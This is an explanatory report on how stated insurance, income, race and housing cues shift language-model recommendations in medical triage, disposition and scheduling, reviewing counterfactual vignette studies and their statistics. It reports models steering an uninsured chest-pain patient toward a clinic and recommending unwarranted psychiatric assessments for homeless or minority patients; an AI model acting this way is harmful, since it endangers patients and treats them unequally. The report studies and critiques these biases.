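# How a patient's insurance, income, race or housing changes what language models recommend in medical triage and scheduling

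## How insurance and personal details reach a triage or booking decision

Medical triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Nurses do most of it, in emergency rooms and over the phone. Hospitals, clinics and patients now also use large language models to judge urgency. These programs are trained on huge amounts of text and generate replies to whatever text a user enters.

Case descriptions often include non-clinical details, such as that the patient has no insurance, sleeps in a shelter or is Black. Experiments have found that adding one of these details, or cues, can change a model's recommendation even when the symptoms stay the same. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, reviewed 24 studies of whether outputs vary systematically with characteristics such as gender, race or age, and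 22 reported that they do. The reviewers warn that studies with negative results are published less often. Only two of the 24 studies looked at socioeconomic status, and one of those found a bias.

### Three decisions

Triage determines how soon someone must see the patient. Referral, or disposition, determines whether the patient goes home, to a clinic, to the emergency room or to a hospital ward. Scheduling determines which appointment the patient gets, on what day and with whom. Booking agents are language-model systems that arrange appointments by voice or text. They are meant for scheduling, but may have to make triage and referral decisions first.

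In American emergency rooms, triage usually means the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US emergency departments use it. The nurse works through four questions in order. A patient who needs an immediate life-saving intervention is level 1. A patient who is in a high-risk situation, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress is generally level 2. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource the visit will take. All blood and urine tests together count as one resource and an X-ray as another, while tablets, splints and crutches count as none. Last, the nurse checks vital signs. In an adult, a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 92% should make the nurse reconsider the level.

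| ESI level | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs a life-saving intervention now | Cardiac arrest, anaphylaxis |
| 2 | High risk, new confusion, or severe pain or distress | Signs of a stroke; fever during chemotherapy |
| 3 | Stable, two or more resources | Blood tests and a chest X-ray |
| 4 | Stable, one resource | Stitches for a simple cut |
| 5 | Stable, no resources | A repeat prescription |

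None of the four questions is about money, race or address. The Emergency Nurses Association also tells nurses to disregard crowding, so a level 2 patient stays level 2 even when every bed is full. The level doesn't determine where a patient goes after emergency care. A patient unconscious from low blood sugar is level 1 on arrival but may well go home after treatment.

### Who pays

The United States has no single health insurer, so asking patients who insures them sorts them into a few groups. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Health Insurance Coverage in the United States*, private insurance covered 66.1% of the population in 2024, mostly through employers. Medicare, which mainly serves people aged 65 and over, covered 19.1%. Medicaid, which Fortune (2026) calls "the government's safety-net health program for low-income Americans", covered 17.6%. These shares overlap because one person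 can have two kinds of coverage in a year.

The uninsured have none of these. *Health Insurance Coverage* (Briones and Cohen, 2026) estimates that 29.8 million people, or 8.8% of the population, were uninsured between February and June 2026. This count includes people whose only plan pays for a single type of service, such as dental care. Uninsured people can still get treatment, but it is expensive. In a survey by the Commonwealth Fund, a health-policy charity, more than 70% of uninsured adults had cost-related problems getting care (Chatlani, *Percentage of people without health insurance is growing*).

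A patient's payer (the insurer, the public programme or the patient) gives some indication of the patient's income and of what will happen after the visit, but no direct information about the illness.

### How a cue gets into the prompt

In a medical product, the prompt (the text a model receives) typically combines the developer's standing instructions with whatever the software has collected about the patient, and any of this material can contain cues. An intake form has a box for insurance, and the software may paste in the whole form. A summary of earlier visits may carry forward a phrase such as "homeless, on Medicaid". Patients may also volunteer a cue in a statement such as "I'm uninsured, so I don't want to go to hospital unless I have to", which also expresses a preference that a good clinician would want to hear.

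Patient details stored in a record can also be wrong. Nearly 4.2 million Texans selected a plan under the Affordable Care Act for 2026, but an advocate interviewed for Texas Public Radio's *Almost 5.2 million Texans lack health insurance* (2026) said that more than 850,000 of them never activated it. A record that included their enrolment but not the unpaid premium would list them as insured.

All of these are stated cues, since the text names the attribute. An implied cue only suggests it, and the usual example is an address. Texas Public Radio gives the 2025 uninsured rate as 16.5% in Texas and 8.4% nationally, so a Texas address alone makes it more likely that a patient is uninsured. Knowing the county allows a finer guess, because the federal government publishes a rate for each of the country's 3,143 counties (U.S. Census Bureau, *Uninsured Rates Down in 65 Counties, Up in 427 Counties*,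 2026). Only testing can show whether a given model uses these associations.

One stated detail about a patient can hint at others. The word "uninsured", for example, is also weak evidence about ethnicity and place. According to the CDC's *U.S. Uninsured Rate Unchanged in 2025* (2026), 21.9% of Hispanic adults under 65 lacked insurance in 2025, compared with 11.3% of Black and 8.5% of White adults. The rate was 18.1% in states that had not expanded Medicaid and 9.0% in states that had. An experimenter who adds the word and sees the answer change has shown that the word matters, but cannot be sure which of its associations caused the change.

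### One case, three versions

Researchers test the effect of a cue by giving a model the same written case, called a vignette, with only that cue changed, and comparing the answers. This counterfactual test isolates the cue's effect. Comparing real insured and uninsured patients would not, because the two groups also differ in age, illness and much else. The following example and its numbers are invented.

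A 46-year-old woman has had pain in her upper abdomen since last night. It gets worse after meals. She has vomited once and has no fever. Should she go to the emergency room now, see a clinic within two days, or stay at home?

The control version stops there. A second version adds "She has private insurance through her employer", and a third adds "She has no health insurance". A chatbot's answers to the same question can vary because its word choice is usually partly random, so the tester submits each version 200 times.

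| Version (invented data) | Sent to emergency room | Rate | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 120 of 200 | 60% | 120 to 80, or 1.50 |
| Privately insured | 124 of 200 | 62% | 124 to 76, or 1.63 |
| Uninsured | 144 of 200 | 72% | 144 to 56, or 2.57 |

The gap between the uninsured and the privately insured version is 72 − 62 = 10 percentage points. Compared with the control, the uninsured version shifts by 12 points and the insured version by 2. Without the control, a reader would see the 10-point gap but not know which of the two sentences produced it.

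Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, tested ten models on 352 records from a children's emergency department. They added one line to each record under the heading "Additional Patient Context", for example "Insurance Status: Uninsured; no coverage for medical services", and left the rest unchanged. (A team at Mount Sinai in New York had earlier used the same approach on 1,000 emergency cases.) The prompt told the models to ignore housing, but in one of the ten, the small general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B, even a line about stable permanent housing made the answer less urgent in 18.18% of cases, while a line about unstable housing or homelessness made it more urgent in 15.62%.

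For each case Aljohani and colleagues subtract the ESI level in the control version from the level with the cue:

shift = ESI with cue − ESI without cue

Since 5 is the least urgent level, a positive result means under-triage relative to the model's own first answer, and a negative result means over-triage. The two need separate counts because they can cancel out in an average. Across all the phrases tested, GPT-OSS-120B, one of the larger models, changed its answer 40.75% of the time, but its average shift was only −0.009 of a level.

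Two further checks make such a result believable. One is to submit an identical prompt several times and see how much the answer varies. Aljohani and colleagues did this five times per case, with randomness switched off where possible. Seven of the ten models never varied, but one gave the same answer all five times in only 3.72% of cases, and they dropped it from the bias analysis. The other check is a positive control, a clinical fact that ought to change the answer. When the added line described a child having a seizure on arrival, the version of Qwen2.5-7B that the team had fine-tuned for triage raised the urgency in every case. Its steady answers under social cues were therefore not simply a failure to respond to added text.

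The choice of vignette also affects whether a test can detect a difference. If the invented patient had arrived grey, sweating and barely conscious, the model would have sent her to the emergency room nearly 200 times out of 200 in each of the three versions. This ceiling effect leaves no room for a difference to appear, and a tester could mistake the matching results for fairness.

### Reading the size of a gap

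Studies report gaps in several units, and the choice of unit can make the same gap look large or small. In the invented data, the emergency referral rate rises from 60% without a cue to 72% for the uninsured version. That is an increase of 12 percentage points (72 − 60), or 20% (12 ÷ 60). A rise from 2% to 2.4% is also a 20% increase, but it affects 4 patients in every 1,000, compared with 120 in the first case.

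An odds ratio compares odds, which are the number of times something happened divided by the number of times it did not. Here it is 2.57 ÷ 1.50, or about 1.71. The referral rate rose by a fifth, although readers often take an odds ratio of 1.71 to mean "71 per cent more likely". That reading is wrong when the outcome is common. When the outcome is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the rates, so a rise from 2% to 2.4%, also a fifth, gives an odds ratio of about 1.2.

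Statistical significance depends on how likely chance would be to produce a gap of that size if the cue had no effect. For the 12-point gap, the probability is about one in ninety, which is below the usual threshold of one in twenty. The 2-point gap for private insurance is far from significant. With 20,000 runs of each version instead of 200, a 2-point gap would easily be significant, though it would be no larger. Conversely, Briones and Cohen found that the uninsured share of adults aged 18 to 64 rose from 11.6% in 2025 to 12.6% in early 2026, a difference of about 1.9 million people, but this was not statistically significant because the survey sample was too small to rule out chance.

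Running one vignette two hundred times shows only how a model responds to that vignette. The results don't support claims about headaches, or about abdominal pain in an 80-year-old man, so serious tests use hundreds of cases.

### What exactly moved

The invented model sent the uninsured woman to the emergency room more often. It may have estimated that she was in more danger, or it may have estimated the same danger but predicted that no clinic would see her within two days. A tester can distinguish these explanations by asking for an urgency level and a destination separately. A cue might also change the appointment slot, even if the urgency level and destination stay the same.

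A change in how dangerous the model judges the patient's condition to be is the hardest to defend. An inflamed gallbladder threatens insured and uninsured patients alike, and the ESI bases urgency on the patient's condition and clinical needs. Aljohani and colleagues argue that race, language, insurance, income and housing should not change the triage level unless they alter clinical severity or the available history. If the concern is that a patient delayed care, a nurse or an intake agent (a system that collects symptoms before a visit) can ask how long the pain has lasted. A model that instead rated uninsured patients as slightly more urgent would be making a reasonable statistical guess, because half of the adults in the survey that Chatlani reports had delayed or avoided care because of cost, so uninsured patients may tend to arrive later in an illness. But that guess also implies that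 an insured patient with the same symptoms is in less danger than she appears.

Disposition is more open to argument because it depends on what happens after the decision. "See a clinic within two days" is poor advice if no clinic will take the patient. A doctor might keep a homeless man with pneumonia overnight and send home an equally ill man who has a bed and someone to watch him. The same kind of detail can also support the opposite advice, as when a model steers an uninsured patient away from the emergency room to spare her the bill. Neither shift is obviously wrong, but each needs a reason that fits the particular patient, which a recommendation without an explanation doesn't provide.

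Insurance has an ordinary administrative use in booking appointments. A clinic needs to know before the visit whether it has a contract with the patient's insurer, and a booking agent helps the patient if it uses this information to find a doctor who accepts her plan. Race has no comparable use. The effect of insurance is harder to judge when it changes the appointment date. If the agent rates two patients as equally urgent but offers one an appointment tomorrow and the other an appointment in three weeks, the second patient loses most of the benefit of the correct rating, and a check of the urgency ratings alone would miss the difference.

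## Vignette experiments that state race, income or housing

Experiments that state a patient's race, income or housing have mostly asked models about urgency, tests and place of care, not about appointment dates. The early ones were small. *Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses* (2023) compared ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard with clinicians on 19 vignettes that varied the patient's gender, race and socioeconomic status. In one case, clinicians suspected coronary artery disease in Black and White men. One chatbot suspected it in White patients of both sexes and in Black men, but not in Black women or in any Hispanic patient. The researchers kept only the first answer to each prompt, so they couldn't tell whether a pattern was consistent or due to chance.

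*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger experiment from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York. The October 2024 preprint (a paper posted before peer review) and the enlarged version that *Nature Medicine* published in April 2025 have different cases and different numbers.

### The two editions

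For the preprint, the team had Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model made by Anthropic, write 500 emergency cases, each with an age, a main complaint, a history, examination findings and vital signs. Two physicians checked 200 of them, and fewer than 5% needed changes. The team then made 24 versions of every case. One was a control version with no cue. The other 23 each named one identity, such as a race, a gender identity, a sexual orientation, an income level or being "unhoused", the study's word for homeless. Nine other models answered four multiple-choice questions about each version:

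- Is the patient urgent or not urgent?
- Does the patient need no further tests, blood tests and a heart tracing, basic imaging such as an X-ray, or advanced imaging such as a CT or MRI scan?
- Should treatment take place as an outpatient, under observation, on a ward or in intensive care?
- Is a mental health assessment indicated?

Multiplying 500 cases by 24 versions, nine models and four questions gives 432,000 answers, so each model answered each question once per version.

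The 2025 edition also used nine models. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), it covered 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and produced more than 1.7 million recommendations. AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI* describes the cases as half real and half synthetic. The 1.7 million recommendations come to about six per model for each version of a case, compared with four in the preprint, so the team must have asked more questions, repeated some, or both.

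The preprint does not report results by insurance status. *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary of the 2025 edition, gives race, gender, sexuality, income and housing as examples but does not mention insurance among them. The summary comes from UCSF CODEX, a group at the University of California, San Francisco, that works on better diagnosis. The results for "low-income" patients therefore do not show what models recommend for uninsured patients, even though people with low incomes are often uninsured.

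### Small shifts in urgency, large shifts in mental health referral

In the preprint, Omar and colleagues scored each model by taking the average answer for each of the 23 groups, measuring how far it was from the control average in either direction, and averaging the 23 distances. On a yes-or-no question, a score of 2% means that the groups' rates differed from the control rate by an average of 2 percentage points.

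| Model | Urgency | Further tests | Place of treatment | Mental health assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.3% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 22.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 8.7% |
| Qwen-2-72B | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 25.0% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1.2% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.4% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 2.2% |
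| Phi-3-medium | 1.1% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 7.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.4% | 9.5% |

Urgency scores range from 0.7 to 2.3%, and mental health scores from 2.2 to 25.0%. These models change their recommendations by race and income in all four columns, but most of the change is in the last column.

The team concluded that neither a model's size nor its type (proprietary or open-source) affected the bias. The table shows no consistent effect of size on the mental health question, where the larger model did worse in the Gemma and Qwen pairs but better in the Llama pair. There is little evidence for the claim about type, because GPT-4o was the only proprietary model. The choice of model clearly matters, since Qwen-2-72B's answers to the mental health question shifted more than ten times as much as Gemma-2-9B's.

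These small urgency scores are probably partly noise. The calculation ignores the direction of differences, so chance differences can't cancel out, and a model would score above zero even if no cue affected it. If a model changed its urgency answer 5% of the time when given the identical prompt again, two runs of the control version over 500 cases would typically differ by about 0.8 points, more than Llama-3.1-8B's score. Omar and colleagues list running each prompt only once among the study's limits. GPT-4o had the highest urgency score of the nine models, but only Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-9B had statistically significant urgency differences.

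The urgency question also left little room for a patient to move up. For Black patients under Llama-3.1-70B, the preprint reports a 2.7% rise in the urgency score and a score difference of 0.050. Together, these imply a control average of about 1.85 (0.050 ÷ 0.027), which makes sense if "not urgent" counted as 1 and "urgent" as 2. If so, the model rated about 85% of control patients and 90% of Black patients urgent, a difference of 5 percentage points. A two-level scale also can't show changes among patients already rated urgent, which the five-level ESI could.

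### Race, housing and income

Omar and colleagues found that the nine models, pooled together, rated Black, Native American, homeless and transgender patients as urgent more often than control patients. The increases were 0.015 to 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 15 to 18 more patients in every 1,000. Gemma-2-9B raised the urgency score of homeless patients by 0.056, the largest urgency shift the team highlights.

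Admission recommendations followed a similar pattern. The models were more likely to recommend a bed on a ward or in intensive care for Black, Arab, Middle Eastern, homeless and transgender patients, and less likely to recommend one for middle-income patients and students. The largest increase was for homeless patients under Phi-3.5-mini, an average of 0.230 steps on the four-step scale. This is roughly equivalent to moving 23 in every 100 patients up one step, for example from outpatient care to observation. The increase for homeless patients under Qwen-2-7B was 0.212 steps.

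Income mattered most for tests. Models recommended more testing for high-income patients than for the control, and less for low-income patients. For high-income patients, the recommended level of testing rose by 0.220 of a step under Qwen-2-72B and 0.088 under Qwen-2-7B. The 2025 edition found the same pattern. Mount Sinai reports that models more often recommended a CT or MRI scan for high-income patients and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients.

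Homelessness and low income are both markers of poverty, but they affected the models' recommendations differently. The models were more likely to label homeless patients as urgent and to recommend admission and a psychiatric assessment for them, while they were less likely to recommend scans for low-income patients. Having nowhere to recover can justify admission, but it is hard to find a similar reason for recommending fewer scans. The models might have been accounting for the cost to low-income patients, although they were asked only what the patient needed.

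Recommending more care than for the control is not necessarily better. The preprint does not give a correct answer for each case, so a shift shows that the model was inconsistent but not which answer was right. UCSF CODEX adds that the differences in the 2025 edition did not match what doctors would recommend.

The preprint's weaker results also need caution because the team made 828 comparisons, covering 23 groups, nine models and four questions. At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, chance alone could make about 40 of these look significant, and the team describes no correction for this in the preprint. The urgency result for Black patients under Llama-3.1-70B has a p-value of 0.035, which is unremarkable among 828 tests. The rise in testing for high-income patients, with a p-value below 0.001, is much less likely to be a fluke. Small real shifts were harder to detect, however, because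 the team used a test designed for unrelated samples, although every group consisted of the same 500 cases.

The 2025 edition did apply a correction. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 review article, the differences by race, housing, income and sexual orientation remained after the correction and appeared in all nine models.

### How large was the mental health effect?

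According to the preprint, GPT-4o was "73.3% more likely" to recommend a mental health assessment for a homeless patient than for the control. This could mean a rise of 73.3 percentage points or a rate 1.733 times as high, but neither reading seems to be correct.

The preprint gives a score difference of 0.840 alongside the 73.3% figure. Dividing 0.840 by 0.733 gives 1.15, which again looks like a control average on a scale where "no" counts as 1 and "yes" as 2. If so, GPT-4o recommended an assessment for about 15% of control patients and 99% of homeless patients, a rise of 84 percentage points to almost seven times the control rate. The 73.3% would be the relative rise in an average score on a scale that starts at 1, which isn't useful to a reader.

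But this explanation doesn't fit all the numbers. For transgender men under GPT-4o, the preprint gives a rise of 40.6% and a difference of 0.584, and the same division implies that 44% of control patients got the recommendation. One model can't have two control rates for the same 500 cases, so at least one of the four figures is probably wrong. The shift for homeless patients was very large on either interpretation, but the 73.3% should not be quoted as a relative or an absolute increase.

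Units also make the pooled results hard to compare. Omar and colleagues put the increase at about 32% for LGBTQIA+ patients and 41% for homeless patients, whereas *AI health literacy* reports that LGBTQIA+ subgroups in the 2025 edition got the recommendation six to seven times as often as other groups. The LGBTQIA+ findings could be consistent, because a rise from 6% to 38% (invented figures) is both an increase of 32 percentage points and a roughly sixfold increase.

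### Back pain and a psychiatric assessment

Omar and colleagues picked out vignettes in which at least five of the nine models changed a mental health assessment from "not indicated" to "indicated" once a cue was present. Two physicians reviewed these vignettes and found no clinical reason for the assessment. One patient was a 45-year-old who had hurt their lower back lifting a heavy box. Another was a 40-year-old with vomiting and diarrhoea, for whom the models changed their answer when the patient was described as Black, unemployed or homeless, among other groups. A third was a 70-year-old with a history of high blood pressure and severe chest pain that spread to the back. Those symptoms can mean a tear in the body's main artery, and a psychiatric assessment could delay emergency treatment.

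Omar and colleagues acknowledge that depression is more common among homeless and LGBTQIA+ people, so some increase might reflect real need. A few extra questions about mood could help a patient whom doctors would otherwise overlook. But the researchers argue that the increase is too large for that explanation, and that it may lead a clinician to attribute a physical symptom to a psychological cause.

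Stereotypes about disadvantaged groups can't fully explain this, because the label "heterosexual" also triggered the recommendation in four of the five example cases. A note about sexual orientation is odd in the file of someone with a bad back, and a model may take its presence as a hint that the visit is about something personal. The control version contained no personal detail, so comparing it with "bisexual" combines the effect of mentioning orientation with the effect of the particular orientation. Comparing "bisexual" with "heterosexual" isolates the second effect, and the pooled results still show a large gap there. Studies of housing have the same problem. Aljohani and colleagues found that even a line about stable housing can change a small model's answer, so a study of homelessness needs a version with a housed patient as well as one that doesn't mention housing.

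### Asking GPT-4o to explain itself

The Mount Sinai team also questioned GPT-4o about 40 cases in which it had recommended an assessment for a version with a cue but not for the control. In 30 cases, its answers included the patient's identity as a reason, for instance that homeless patients are more vulnerable to mental illness and that doctors tend to miss it. The team calls this explicit bias. It uses the term implicit bias for the other 10 cases, where the recommendation changed but the answers didn't include identity as a reason.

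The team then tested whether GPT-4o would keep its recommendation after they drew attention to the identity or removed it. GPT-4o withdrew the recommendation in 20 of the 30 explicit cases and 4 of the 10 implicit ones. When it kept the recommendation, it cited symptoms, stress or the emergency setting.

These reversals are weak evidence that the model can correct itself. Omar and colleagues don't describe challenging sound recommendations in the same way, so GPT-4o may have changed its answers only because it was questioned. The model's stated reasons also don't reliably explain what produced its first answer. With only 10 implicit cases, the difference between 4 in 10 and 20 in 30 could easily be due to chance.

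UCSF CODEX reports that prompting reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases in the 2025 edition. This may well be the same 20 out of 30. If so, the researcher already knew which answers had shifted and went back to argue about them, which a clinic can't do with its own patients. The figure would not show that an instruction given in advance prevents two-thirds of the shifts.

### Three further studies

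Later studies used similar methods in other areas of medicine. Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, had ten models answer four questions about 100 clinic patients with digestive complaints. Each case had a control version and 33 versions with a cue. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, had 12 models answer five yes-or-no questions about 100 emergency cases. They also used 34 versions of each case but submitted every prompt ten times, which reduces the preprint's main source of noise.

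In a third study, *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality*, Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to write nursing care plans for a heart patient who becomes upset and insults a nurse after a failed attempt to insert a drip. They varied the patient's sex, age, income, education and urban or rural residence, and generated 100 plans for each of the 96 combinations.

| Study | Cases | Models | Answers | Homeless patients | Low-income patients |
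|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar and colleagues, preprint | 500 | 9 | 432,000 | More urgent, more admissions, more mental health assessments | Fewer tests |
| Levartovsky and colleagues | 100 | 10 | 136,000 | More mental health referrals | More mental health referrals |
| Tessler and colleagues | 100 | 12 | 2,040,000 | Fewer mental health referrals | More brain imaging |
| Bai and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 9,600 plans | Not tested | Less often a change to the patient's surroundings |

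The digestive study's results are broadly similar to the preprint's. Compared with the control, the odds of a mental health referral were 1.63 times as high for Black homeless patients, 1.49 times as high for low-income patients and 1.48 times as high for unemployed patients. Homeless patients of every race had higher odds than the control. These results remained significant after Levartovsky and colleagues applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among significant results. The odds ratios alone aren't enough to work out how many more patients were referred, because that also depends on how common referrals were in the control version.

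The dizziness study found the opposite for mental health referrals. Homeless patients were 7.7 percentage points less likely than the control to get one, Black homeless patients 9.1 points less likely, and Black transgender women 12.2 points less likely, although the digestive study had found higher odds for Black transgender women. Low-income patients were 4.0 points more likely to get a brain scan, whereas the preprint had found less testing for them.

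Chance is unlikely to explain these reversals. In the dizziness study, for example, the 95% interval for homeless patients runs from 5.9 to 9.5 points below the control. Tessler and colleagues used different models and different complaints, and either difference could explain the reversals. Dizziness can come from anxiety, so the control patients may already have had a high referral rate, which had room to fall. Developers may also have trained newer models to avoid linking homelessness with mental illness and overcorrected, but this is a guess. A model tested on one complaint may not shift in the same direction on another.

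The direction of the effect is also unclear for race. Omar and colleagues' systematic review describes a study by Zack and colleagues in which GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging less often for patients from underrepresented racial groups. In the Mount Sinai preprint, language models rated Black patients' cases as more urgent and recommended admission more often, but the tests they recommended did not change significantly.

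Unlike the preprint, both specialty studies tested combined identities. In the dizziness study, the intervals for homeless patients and Black homeless patients overlap, so it isn't clear that stating race had any effect beyond that of stating homelessness.

The nursing study has little to do with triage, but it shows that income can affect free text as well as multiple-choice answers. Plans for low-income patients were 10% less likely than plans for high-income patients to include changes to the patient's surroundings (about 63% would include them if 70% of the high-income plans did). Yet when experienced heart nurses rated 500 of the plans on a five-point scale, they scored plans for low-income patients higher than those for middle-income patients, by 0.33 points for completeness and 0.18 for practical use. Bai and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 wrote simpler and more directive plans for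 poorer patients, much as some doctors explain less to patients they assume won't follow. The nurses may have preferred these plans because they were focused. All 9,600 plans are for the same scenario. None comes from a control version, so the study can't establish whether GPT-4 changed its plans for poor patients or for rich ones.

The four studies are only partly independent. Mahmud Omar and Eyal Klang co-wrote the Mount Sinai, digestive and dizziness papers, which share much of their method, and in at least the first two a language model wrote the cases. A flaw in the approach could therefore appear in more than one of them. The nursing study comes from a separate team, led from Wuhan University.

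### Studies that found no difference

The systematic review by Omar and colleagues reports that 22 of 24 studies found some bias, but its results table suggests a lower number. Four entries report little or no bias: one on gender in reading emotions, one on the translation of kidney transplant information, and two on race. The review also says that 10 of 11 studies found racial bias, which can't be right if two of the 11 found none. Many of the 24 studies tested things unrelated to triage, such as recommendation letters and pictures of surgeons.

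One of the two null results on race concerns triage. Ito, Kadomatsu and colleagues (2023), in *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4*, tested GPT-4 on 45 vignettes with known answers, asking whether each patient needed emergency care, non-emergency care or self-care. The model was right in 30 of the 45 cases without a racial cue, in 30 when the patient was White or Asian, and in 28 when the patient was Black or Hispanic. None of the differences was significant.

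This is weak evidence that race had no effect. With 45 cases, only a large gap would have been statistically significant. When Ito and colleagues asked GPT-4 the same questions three times, only 36 of the 45 triage answers stayed the same, so random variation could easily hide a difference of two cases. Counting correct answers also hides changes that cancel out. With a Hispanic patient, GPT-4 got two more emergencies right, three fewer non-emergencies and one fewer self-care case, so at least six answers changed even though the total fell by only two.

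A stronger null result comes from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), which tested the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote the 60 vignettes, and three physicians set the correct answer for each on a four-level scale from staying at home to going to the emergency department. The team submitted each vignette in 16 versions that varied race, sex and other details. The tool recommended too low a level of care for Black patients in 17.0% of cases and for White patients in 14.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

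The design could detect other influences. When a friend or relative in the vignette played down the symptoms, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of borderline cases, compared with 3.3% without such a remark. Omar, Klang and Girish Nadkarni worked on both this study and the Mount Sinai study, so the group has published results that go against its earlier findings.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT Health may have safeguards that general-purpose models lack. But their data are consistent with anything from an 8-point advantage for Black patients to a 14-point disadvantage. The preprint's shift of less than 2 points in urgency for Black patients would be too small to detect in a study the size of theirs. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other on urgency, and neither rules out a difference that would matter to a clinic with thousands of patients.

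A very large test can have the opposite problem of making trivial differences statistically significant. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (2026) covers 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much newer model than those in the preprint, recommended slightly more invasive treatment for Black, Asian and Middle Eastern patients than for White patients. Each difference had a p-value below 0.001, but the treatment score shifted by only 0.013 to 0.017. Newer models can therefore still show the effect, though it was tiny in this case.

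### Does more clinical detail help?

A cue is likely to affect a model's answer most when the rest of the case is ambiguous. The dizziness study tested this with vignettes that varied in how clearly they pointed to a diagnosis, and the shifts in mental health referral were largest in the ambiguous ones. An older study by Yeh and colleagues, included in the review by Omar and colleagues, found that GPT-3.5's answers showed bias by age, disability and socioeconomic status when the prompt gave no context, and less bias when the prompt was detailed. The follow-up questioning of GPT-4o is also consistent with this, since vague physical complaints were among the main factors behind its mental health recommendations.

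Clinical detail does not fully remove the effect. The 70-year-old's symptoms were specific, with severe chest pain spreading to the back, yet most of the nine models still recommended a mental health assessment when certain cues were present.

Adding clinical findings may also cause errors. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote each scenario twice, once with only symptoms and history and once with test results, vital signs or examination findings added. The added findings raised ChatGPT Health's overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, mostly because it stopped sending people with minor complaints to a doctor. But in emergencies it rated urgency too low in 56.2% of answers with the findings and 46.9% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. None of these figures measure the effect of race.

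Patients who describe their symptoms from home rarely have test results or vital signs to add. An intake agent therefore tends to start with little clinical detail and can get more only by asking questions. The dizziness study found the largest shifts in similarly sparse descriptions.

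## Vignette experiments that state insurance or give only a ZIP code

In February 2023, Nastasi, Courtright and colleagues asked the original version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, 96 questions written in the voice of a patient (*A vignette-based evaluation of ChatGPT’s ability*, 2023). Every question gave the patient's age, race and gender and mentioned either "good insurance" or "no insurance". In a third of the questions, the patient asked whether to have a cholesterol test in the next month. In another third, the patient's chest pain had started 20 minutes earlier, and they asked whether to go to the emergency room. In the rest, a patient with severe heart failure had to choose between aggressive treatment and palliative care, which concentrates on relieving symptoms. After each answer, the researchers asked ChatGPT to explain further.

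ChatGPT mentioned insurance in 37 of the 96 answers, often to suggest a cheaper place to get care, such as a community health centre. The team reports an odds ratio of 9.76 for such mentions in uninsured versus insured patients. With 48 patients in each group, this corresponds to 30 uninsured patients (63%) and 7 insured ones (15%), since (30 ÷ 18) ÷ (7 ÷ 41) = 9.76. Suggesting a low-cost clinic is useful to someone who needs a cholesterol test and worries about the bill.

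ChatGPT advised an uninsured 25-year-old with crushing pain on the left side of the chest to go either to a community health clinic or to the emergency room. It recommended only the emergency room when the same patient had insurance. Suggesting a clinic is dangerous because the pain could come from a heart attack, and the two physicians who rated the answers judged the advice to the uninsured patient inappropriate.

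This was one of eight answers for uninsured patients with crushing pain, which is too few to estimate how often the problem occurs. Nastasi and colleagues submitted each question once and acknowledge that they couldn't detect random variation. The chest-pain questions also had a ceiling effect. ChatGPT recommended the emergency room for all 32, even though half described burning pain after spicy food, so the clinic could appear only as an alternative. Every question mentioned insurance, so there was no control version without it.

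### Transfers in three Chinese models

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, ran a much larger test on three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan. They used 19 cases from NEJM Healer, a set of training cases linked to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Ten patients were in an emergency department and nine in an outpatient clinic, with complaints such as chest pain, breathlessness, headache and cough. Each version of a case gave the patient's sex, ethnicity (Han or minority), education (primary school or university), income (low or high) and insurance (yes or no), making 32 possible combinations. The team submitted every combination for each case 25 times to each model, which produced 45,600 answers.

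This design separates insurance from income, which tend to go together in real patients. For both insured and uninsured patients, half of the answers were about someone with a high income and half about someone with a low income, so stated income can't explain a difference between the two groups.

The models recommended a transfer to another health facility 4.5 percentage points less often for insured patients than for uninsured ones, a difference of about 1,030 answers out of 22,800 in each group. The gap between high and low incomes was 0.8 points, or about 180 answers. Both gaps were statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but the samples were large enough for even the small income gap to reach significance. The insurance gap was significant in 16 of the 19 cases, so a single unusual vignette can't explain it.

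Most of the 4.5-point average gap came from Qwen. The average gives the three models equal weight, so if Ernie and Baichuan had shown no gap, Qwen's would have been 13.5 points. A hospital that chose its model based on the average could therefore get a much larger gap, or almost none.

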